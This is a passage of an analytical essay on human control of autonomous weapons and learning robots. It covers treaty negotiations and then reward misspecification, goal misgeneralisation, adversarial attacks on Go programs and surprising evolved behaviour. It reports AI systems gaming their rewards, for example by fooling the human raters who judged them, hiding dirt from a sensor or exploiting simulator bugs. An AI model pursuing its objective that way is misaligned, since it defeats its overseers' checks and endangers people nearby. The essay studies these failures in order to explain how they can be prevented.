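In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof examined how armed forces choose and strike targets in practice. Before a pilot takes off for a planned strike, other people have selected the target, checked the intelligence, estimated the harm to civilians, chosen the bomb and obtained legal advice. The pilot may never see the target and may release a guided bomb at coordinates that someone else supplied. If only the pilot's knowledge counted, many ordinary air strikes would not be under meaningful human control. Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the organisation and its procedures.

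Her account describes industry well, where a manufacturer, a site manager and a shift supervisor each control part of what a vehicle does. It also makes missing control easier to overlook, because each can assume that another has dealt with a problem. For example, with the vehicle that detects crouching people badly, the organisation has the knowledge, but no one can use it to set the right limits.

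These accounts disagree partly over what "meaningful human control" means. *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control* (Scott Robbins, 2023) analyses how differently people use the term. The human may be an operator or an organisation, the control may apply to a single action or to the rules behind it, and "meaningful" may mean good enough for safety, for the law or for assigning blame. A warehouse with careful procedures but a supervisor too slow to prevent a collision could therefore pass Ekelhof's test and fail Roff and Moyes's, even if both sides agreed on the facts.

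### Wood's case for limits set in advance

Wood completely rejects the demand for human control during operation. He thinks that requiring control over individual attacks is a ban in disguise, since it would forbid anti-missile systems that armies have used for decades. It would also forbid bombs that scatter smaller warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each warhead will land. He adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. ("Policy" here means rules that people set, not a trained network.) In Wood's view, meaningful human control requires people only in the policy loop.

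Wood's main example is the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it turns the heating and cooling on and off without him, but the temperature is still his doing. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and needs a warmer room, the thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason. It therefore fails the tracking condition, yet Wood thinks it is obviously under his control.

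Because an ordinary thermostat might seem too simple to count as autonomous, Wood imagines a smart one that estimates how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve its estimates. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the device cools the room and makes the colleague uncomfortably cold. Even if Wood could change the setting only early in the morning, he would blame his own forgetfulness, not a lack of control.

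Wood applies this to an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when no farmer is in the fields. She can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, or load a list of markings that it must not strike. Each measure narrows what the weapon might do. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user can do more than switch it on, and understands it well enough to reasonably foresee and narrow down what it will bring about.

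He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgment. His main example is software that recommends targets, because officers who defer to it no longer really decide, even though they approve every strike. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a military law institute at West Point, describes such a case. In the first phase of the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. These operators were in the loop, but they may have had less control than an artillery officer who plans a strike carefully and cannot call back the shell.

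### Does the thermostat argument cover a trained policy?

The thermostat is a persuasive example because its owner knows roughly what it will do at any setting, and the worst it can do is make the room uncomfortable or, for a sick visitor, unhealthy. A trained policy may be harder to predict and able to do more harm.

Suppose the site manager restricts version A of the warehouse vehicle to certain aisles, to 1.5 metres per second and to the day shift. She knows these limits exactly, but within them the network can move the vehicle in an enormous number of ways, and she knows only how it behaved in tests. This would hardly matter if the hall were locked and empty, since the worst outcome would be a damaged rack, or if the vehicle were too light and slow to injure anyone. But a vehicle carrying a one-tonne load at 1.5 metres per second can crush a picker against a rack without exceeding any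 of its limits.

By Wood's standard of competence, the manager does not yet have meaningful control in this case, because she cannot reasonably foresee what the vehicle will do. But he argues in his conclusion that people control even unpredictable systems. He compares such systems to fragmentation weapons, whose users control where and when they explode but not where each fragment goes.

The comparison with a grenade doesn't work well for a neural network. Nobody can predict the path of a single fragment, but tests can establish how far and how densely fragments fly, and the next grenade of the same type will behave much like the last. A network's errors may depend on a feature that was missing from every test. If everyone in the tests wore a yellow vest, a vehicle that gives way only to people in yellow vests could have a perfect record, and that record would not measure the risk to anyone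 else. Tests can give the manager the kind of knowledge a grenadier has only if they resemble the conditions of use.

Another of Wood's examples shows how little he requires for control. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. That control is a good reason to blame the shooter, but it does not make people nearby any safer. Wood's argument is much stronger on who is responsible for a system than on how people guide what it does.

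Limits set in advance can therefore replace a person on the loop if even the worst behaviour within those limits is tolerable, or if relevant tests have shown how the policy behaves within them. Otherwise, a person should be able to step in if there is time. If there isn't, the remaining option is to tighten the limits.

Wood's argument excludes machines that learn in the field. His smart thermostat seems to be one, since it uses learning to improve. The example still fits his argument if the thermostat learns only how to measure the warmth he feels, while the target temperature stays where he set it. Governments have relied on a similar distinction in trying to regulate autonomous weapons.

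### What states have agreed

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, gave their expert group three years, from 2024 to 2026, to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, and its provisional text of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

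The December text prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by several measures:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for the weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
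- The weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Because of the words "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after an hour could satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could reach it during that hour. The December text was therefore closer to Wood than to Roff and Moyes on whether a person must be able to step in.

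Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of an earlier requirement that the effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for the weapon's use. It considered these qualities essential to meaningful control. The deletion matters a good deal for trained policies because engineers can anticipate a neural network's effects statistically, from thousands of test runs, without being able to explain any of them. Such evidence would satisfy the December wording, but the earlier version would also have required an explanation.

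According to the Lieber Institute, the United States delegation refused the term "human control" at a session in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This fits the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission, so a defence against drones may need less human input while it is running than an armed drone circling over a city. The delegation argued that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would hamper American forces against opponents who ignored it. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the same session.

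By July the four deleted qualities had returned in a different place, paragraph 39(c) of the new draft, which required them of the weapons' "operation and functioning", according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The rule on learning had apparently become stricter too. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty described paragraph 36 as ensuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and did not mention a threshold of significance.

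During the last week of talks, delegates argued over the chair's proposal to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate explained that the older phrase suggested ongoing human control over the system, whereas people might instead exercise judgment through its design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

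Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross took a position between the two sides, saying that the laws of war do not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon but do require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural".

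The Red Cross's position is the most useful for trained systems. It allows people to exercise control in advance, as Wood wants, but whether they have succeeded depends on the weapon's effects. Someone who has set clear limits but cannot say what the weapon will do within them has not succeeded.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the result to the committee preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention. The agreed elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. They also require that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of such weapons in different circumstances.

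States began interpreting the wording before they adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript of a formal session earlier that day, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct human control at every phase. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that a weapon is still covered if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects the objects within it. The agreed elements would therefore cover Wood's example of a commander who sends out a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square.

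Austria complained at the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental last-minute changes to the text and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia wanted each state to decide the specific forms of human control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

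The Review Conference did not authorise such negotiations. According to Jurist, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference also works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the negotiations on 21 November. The expert group instead received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

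### What the learning clause would allow and forbid

One clause in the December text is the clearest attempt so far to regulate learning in autonomous weapons. How much it would restrict depends mainly on what counts as a mission parameter, which the text does not define. The obvious candidates are the limits the text lists elsewhere on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.

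A weapon with a frozen policy would satisfy the clause's limit on learning, even if nobody understood its network. But the clause covers every way a system might modify its mission, so it would still forbid some frozen policies, such as one that could send a drone to search beyond its assigned area. For other opaque frozen policies, protection has to come from the requirement that people can anticipate their effects, and from the testing that the GGE on LAWS text recommends before deployment.

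The clause would not forbid all continuing learning either. A weapon could learn to fly more steadily in wind while its targets and area stayed fixed. Türkiye's delegate read the September text this way, as permitting autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human had authorised. A maker could also collect data during missions, retrain the policy elsewhere and install the new version with human approval, because the system would not be learning in real time. If the new version significantly affected how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, the December text would call for a legal review.

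The difficult case is a weapon that keeps learning to recognise its targets. Its instructions may specify "tanks" throughout, while what it treats as a tank gradually changes. A narrow reading of the clause allows this because the mission parameter has stayed the same, while a broad reading forbids it because the weapon has changed its own target type. The broad reading makes more sense, since the purpose of limiting a weapon to tanks is to determine what it will hit. Even on the narrow reading, those responsible would have to anticipate the weapon's effects, and they could hardly do so if what it classified as a tank changed between engagements.

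The word "significantly" is also a problem because a learning system usually changes in small steps, none of which may be significant by itself. If people compare each version only with the one before, they can miss a large overall change. They would have to compare the current version with the last one that somebody approved.

These rules apply only to weapons, but a similar clause for the warehouse would have the same strengths and weaknesses. It would forbid the vehicles in version C from extending their own working area, whether by reinforcement learning or by exchanging evolved controllers. It would not stop version B's drift towards the pickers if the site manager's parameters covered only aisles, speed and working hours, and not a minimum distance from people.

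## Why is it hard to foresee what a reinforcement learner will do?

Limits set in advance protect people only if someone knows roughly what a policy will do within those limits. But the designers of a reinforcement learner write only the reward, and the behaviour that earns it often surprises them.

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected value, V(π) = E[G], where G is the discounted sum of rewards. E is an average over everything that depends on chance, such as where a trip starts and how the pickers move. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make explicit that the average also runs over "levels", the different layouts and situations a simulator can produce. The designers choose the reward, the discount factor and the mix of training situations, but not the policy. A large network can usually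 represent many policies of almost equal value, and these may behave very differently in situations that were rare or absent in training.

### Rewards that leave something out

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximises it serves the designers' real aims less well than the best available policy. For example, a reward for the average speed of traffic can lead self-driving cars to block a motorway's slip road. A few cars then stand still, but the average stays high because the many cars already on the motorway keep moving fast.

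Suppose the warehouse vehicle earns one point per pallet and loses a fixed number of points for each near miss. A careful policy moves 30 pallets an hour with no near misses, while a fast one moves 45 with 0.5 near misses an hour. Both collect reward at a steady rate, so discounting affects them equally and we can compare them by their hourly scores.

With a penalty of 20, the fast policy scores 45 − 20 × 0.5 = 35 and beats the careful one, which scores 30. With a penalty of 40, it scores 25 and loses. The two are equal at a penalty of 30. The designers could easily calculate this if they knew beforehand what both policies would do, but they usually don't, because they use training to find the policies.

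Even the penalty of 40 works only if the sensors register every near miss. Suppose the sensors face forward, and a third policy drives as fast as the second but cuts corners, so that most of the people it nearly hits are beside it. It has 0.5 near misses an hour, like the second, but the sensors register only 0.1. It scores 45 − 40 × 0.1 = 41, more than either of the others, so training will favour it. The penalty would have to exceed 150 for the careful policy to score highest again, and no penalty would be enough if the sensors registered none of these near misses.

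This reward is "hackable" as Skalse and colleagues (2022) define the term, in a definition restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). A stand-in reward is hackable if it scores some policy above another that is better by the true reward. Pan and colleagues (2022), cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), classify the underlying errors. A penalty of 20 would be a misweighting, since the reward would contain the right things in the wrong proportions. Counting registered near misses instead of real ones is an ontological error, because the designers measure something other than what they care about. Counting near misses only in the main aisles would be an error of scope.

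Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation with the same kind of fault. A cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. After 500 practice runs rewarded by the sensor's count, the robot scored 23 out of 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin. Osei then trained a second robot with demonstrations of proper cleaning and with penalties for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end. It delivered two of the four pieces of dirt and also scored 23, so nobody could have told the two robots apart by their sensor scores. Osei could write the penalties only because both ways of gaming the score were already known.

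Similar things happen when nobody has planted the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. In one well-known case, researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that it probably would not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon. People therefore cannot judge a reward without also examining the environment where the learner will collect it.

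The problem remains when people decide the reward. In another account, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which looked more like grasping an object. The hand learned to appear to grasp the object by moving between it and the camera. An automatic judge can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that interprets images and text rewarded a simulated robot for an assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

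Designers usually deal with such faults by training a policy, watching it and correcting the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate part of this work. In their method, judges compare a run by the newly trained policy with one by an older policy considered safe, and the method learns a correction to the reward from their choices. On standard test problems for reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn the whole reward this way. It seems a practical way to find a wrong penalty in the warehouse, but it depends on the judges recognising bad behaviour, which the people who watched the robot hand failed to do.

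### Goals that come apart in new conditions

Training can also produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

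Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something that matched the intended goal only during training. In a second game they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

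A success rate can conceal this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but many coins lay on its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters, not that it had partly learned to seek coins.

More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

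Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare situations may have no effect on what an agent learns. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal loses at most α on average, where α is the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. In practice, training stops at some policy whose average return is within a small amount ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal. A vehicle trained in a simulator where one trip in a thousand involves a person without a yellow vest could ignore such people and still come within 0.1 per cent of the highest score.

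In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was nearly always in the same corner. Standard training failed until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. In another maze game, 1 per cent was enough. The necessary share evidently depends on the task, and a designer would struggle to know it in advance.

To remedy this, they add a second program that looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible result, and trains the policy on those levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is low enough cannot misgeneralise in this way. With practical versions of the method, it was enough for 1 per cent of the mazes in the corner game to be unusual. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The method would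 help in the warehouse because the engineers would not need to notice that all their simulated pickers wear vests. However, their simulator would still have to be capable of producing a person without a vest, and the reward would have to be right in that case.

### Weak spots in strong players

A program that performs extremely well on average can still make simple blunders. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program to play only against a fixed copy of KataGo and exploit its mistakes. This program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

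The attacking program is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to leave a large ring of stones open to capture. The attack still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo looked ahead through ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to the program's training. KataGo then never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92 per cent of games. In the second, attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games after less than 5 per cent as much training as the defender,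 though it did less well when the defender looked further ahead. The third defence was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, but it had the same weakness. The two defences that relied on extra training worked against the attacks used in that training but failed against variations that a human player would handle easily.

These win rates against KataGo don't predict accident rates in a warehouse, because pickers aren't searching for ways to make a vehicle crash. But KataGo already had the weakness when it was beating professionals, and ordinary games had not revealed it. Likewise, a long record of good driving shows only how a policy handles the situations it usually meets. To learn how it handles unusual situations, someone has to look for them deliberately.

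### From the simulator to the floor

Every simulator differs from reality in some way, and *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several of these gaps. In a dynamics gap, the machine moves differently from its model, as when a wet floor lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance. In a distribution gap, the real site contains layouts or objects that were absent from training. In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as a success that would be a failure in reality, such as a pallet left in the right place but about to tip over. These gaps matter more for a controller than for a program that labels photographs, because each mistake a controller makes changes the situation it faces next and may take it further from the situations it was trained on.

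A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary friction, loads, lighting and other conditions at random during training. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), many projects have used this and related methods to successfully transfer what robots learned in simulation to the real world, but the gap between simulation and reality remains one of the most pressing problems in the field.

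Recent tests of robot arms show that a model can perform well under normal conditions but much worse when those conditions change. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a simulated benchmark, one model completed 95 per cent of tasks under normal conditions and 49.67 per cent under disturbances. Another completed 94 per cent and 58.33 per cent, so a buyer who compared only the normal scores would have chosen the less robust model. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already found large drops in performance after small changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. Most such models learn largely from human demonstrations, so these results are better evidence about learned controllers in general than about reinforcement learning in particular.

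A reinforcement learner is also hard to predict because running the same training twice can produce two different policies. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and all later random choices. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots learned in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but required such precise timing that it tended to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added random errors to their movements in simulation and kept the one that performed best. They found that this test predicted real performance well.

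That is encouraging for a manufacturer, who can train ten policies, test them all and deliver one. But it also means that approving a reward and a training procedure does not amount to approving a vehicle. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward designs with three seeds each and found larger differences between runs than between designs. If the manufacturer later retrains the vehicle with the same settings, somebody has to test the result as a new policy.

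### Exploration and learning in use

A reinforcement learner finds better behaviour by trying actions whose results are not yet known. Osei's cleaning robot acted at random at first and still chose one action in twenty at random at the end of training. Random actions are harmless in a simulator, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a policy which will be safe once trained may still cause harm while it collects experience. If version B of the warehouse vehicle made ten decisions a second and explored in one of every thousand, it would take 36 experimental actions an hour among the pickers.

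What a learner discovers depends partly on luck. Osei's robot was always likely to discover the trick of covering dirt before it learned to deliver it, because covering dirt takes a single action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that random behaviour rarely completes. Other loopholes are harder to find. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot could raise its own reward by staying in a certain region. Random movement rarely led to this discovery, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found the trick once a legitimate target happened to lie inside the region. A vehicle that learns in use could similarly pass every test before delivery and discover a loophole months later, when an ordinary order takes it to a place where the loophole can be found.

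The reward can change without anyone editing it. Suppose version B has learned to drive carefully under a penalty of 40, because careful driving scores 30 and fast driving would score only 25. Then dirt collects on a scanner, and the vehicle registers only one near miss in five. Fast driving now scores 41, so further learning will make the vehicle drive faster. Version A might also detect less with a dirty scanner, but its policy is frozen, so it would not learn to drive faster.

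Explicit safety limits during learning help only partly. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained simulated robots that lost a limb and later regained it. With every method, violations of the safety limits increased just after a change, even though the limits stayed the same. One method that combined such limits with protection against forgetting earlier skills led to fewer violations than a method that only prevented forgetting, and its violations generally declined over time.

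*Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learners should keep learning after deployment and rejects the idea that frozen policies are safer. Conditions change, so a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a good reason to monitor and replace frozen policies, but it does not make a policy that changes in use any easier to predict, which matters a great deal for control. When a frozen policy starts to fail because the warehouse has changed, engineers can compare the new conditions with the ones they tested. With version B, they would also have to work out how the vehicle's policy had changed.

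### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a vehicle's failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour.

This is weaker than it sounds. Twenty copies of version A, each working ten hours a day, complete 1,000 hours in five days. If nobody is hurt in that time, the injury rate could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, or three every five days. However long a clean record is, it cannot rule out an average of three injuries over the next period of equal length. To show that the vehicles injure someone less than once in a million hours, the fleet would need three million hours without an injury, which would take about 41 years.

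The difficulty predates learned controllers. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical software would need impossible amounts of testing. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

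Tests are much better at revealing frequent dangers than rare ones. The fast policy, which has a near miss every two hours on average, has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour test without one. But the testers need their own cameras, because if they rely on sensors that register only 0.1 near misses an hour, more than a third of such tests will record none.

The bound of 3/*n* also holds only if the policy and the conditions stay the same. Millions of hours are easy to run in a simulator, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. If a maker retrains the policy every month, the fleet completes about 6,000 hours with each version, so even a month without failures supports only a claim of less than one failure in 2,000 hours. Version B's policy changes continually, so the calculation may not strictly apply to any period.

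Testers can learn more per hour by choosing difficult situations, such as a person without a vest, a wet floor or a late stop signal. They should also combine these situations. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) points out that testing disturbances separately does not show whether a robot that copes with each one will cope with all of them at once. Testers should repeat tests as well. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers tested the same frozen policies twice on a real robot arm, with objects in the same ten positions, and got different scores.

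### Reading and proving what a policy will do

Engineers know about all these sources of surprise, so a training team can hardly claim that the kinds of risk involved were unforeseeable. It is harder to predict a policy's behavior well enough to let it work near people, and researchers are trying two approaches that go beyond testing.

One way to predict what a learner will do is to look inside its network. Langosco and colleagues did this with their CoinRun agent, which had a policy network and a critic network. The critic estimated how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. An engineer who saw this could have known that something was wrong before anyone moved the coin, but could not have predicted exactly what the agent would do. The critic gave the highest values to positions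 beside the final wall, so the engineer might have expected the agent to stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far.

Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving the policy a readable form, such as a short decision tree that lists what the vehicle does at each distance and speed. A manager can then object to a rule before it hurts anyone. This is feasible if the inputs are a few meaningful measurements, but much less feasible if they are camera images or if driving well takes thousands of branches.

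The other approach is mathematical proof, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews in detail. In the simplest case, engineers describe a set of possible sensor readings and a set of forbidden actions. They might require that the vehicle never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error up to a certain size. One kind of program either finds a reading that leads to a forbidden action or proves that none exists. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

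A faster kind of program calculates limits within which all the network's outputs must lie. If these limits exclude every forbidden action, the program has proved the property. If they don't, the limits may be too loose, so the program divides the readings into smaller sets and repeats the calculation for each.

Some methods map the whole region of readings in which a policy acts unsafely, so that engineers can retrain the policy there or keep the machine out of those situations. On a small collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods took between 0.3 and 13 seconds. The approximate maps are useful for repairing a policy, but they missed about 10 per cent of the unsafe region.

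These proofs would be valuable for the warehouse vehicle's distance scanner, whose readings are easy to describe in numbers. They would help much less with the yellow vests, because to prove that the vehicle stops for everyone, engineers would need a mathematical description of every camera image that contains a person, and nobody has one.

A proof about single decisions also doesn't cover their combined effect. A policy can choose acceptably at every step and still reach a position where the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Proofs about whole trips must model how the vehicle and its surroundings move, and they quickly become too large to compute. Some researchers therefore build in the proof from the start, as in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026), which trains a controller together with a mathematical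 certificate of how it will behave. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from a finished controller that has failed verification and changes it until it passes. This is difficult because the decision that needs correcting may come several steps before the collision.

All such guarantees depend on the model of the surroundings. If the engineers assume that pickers walk at no more than two metres per second, their proof does not cover a picker who runs. Fleets complicate this further because each vehicle is part of the others' surroundings. According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question when checking each machine separately is enough to show that a team of them is safe.

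## Can people keep control of robots that evolve?

Whether people can keep control depends mainly on when the robots evolve. If the operator of version C, the fleet of twenty warehouse vehicles, evolves controllers in a simulator and freezes the best one, it can be tested in the same ways as version A's policy. If the vehicles keep evolving during their shifts, every offspring is an untested controller. It also inherits whatever made its parents score well, which may include a fault that the fitness function did not penalise.

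Some robots can adapt during use even though they evolve only beforehand. Silva and colleagues describe a method from 2015 in which evolutionary search in simulation first builds a map of many ways for a robot to walk. If the real robot's performance later drops, perhaps because it has broken a leg, the robot tries promising gaits from the map until one works well enough. The operator of version C could similarly give the vehicles a set of approved driving styles for wet floors and heavy loads. The vehicles would adapt less freely than if they kept evolving, but people would have had a chance to examine every controller they ran.

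Such a map can still contain surprises. The team behind the method searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each of a robot's six feet touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground. But the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

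### Surprises in simulators and circuits

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such accounts from 90 submissions, so their collection shows what can happen but not how often. Many of the accounts involve a fitness measure that left out something the designers wanted, the same fault that misleads reinforcement learners. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed score. Sims then let each creature settle before the timing began.

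In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and the fitness function favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. These solutions braked so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store, so the simulator recorded it as zero.

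A third experiment shows that disabling a capability may not prevent a robot from using it. Researchers wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers open around it, and the arm could then carry the box as before. An engineer who disables a vehicle's lifting fork and then lets its controllers evolve should therefore check whether the vehicle can still lift.

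The behaviour of a system evolved on physical hardware may depend on properties of the material that are not in any design document. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone using only 100 logic cells, with no clock or outside components. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each generation's fifty candidates onto the real chip, one at a time, and measured each one's output for five seconds. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

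Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them, but these included some that had no connected path to the output, so an engineer checking the circuit diagram would have dismissed them as irrelevant. Holding one such cell constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

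Thompson found that his circuit worked over the whole ten-degree range it had been exposed to during evolution. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent, and another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. In a more dramatic retelling, Lehman and colleagues say the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip.

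Even so, copying the genotype exactly did not reproduce the behaviour exactly. This weakens one of the main advantages of freezing a controller, which is that a test on one machine applies to its copies. The problem is smaller for a neural network that runs on an ordinary computer, though motors and sensors also differ between vehicles. Thompson planned to evaluate every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Version C's operator could similarly score each controller on several vehicles, including worn ones.

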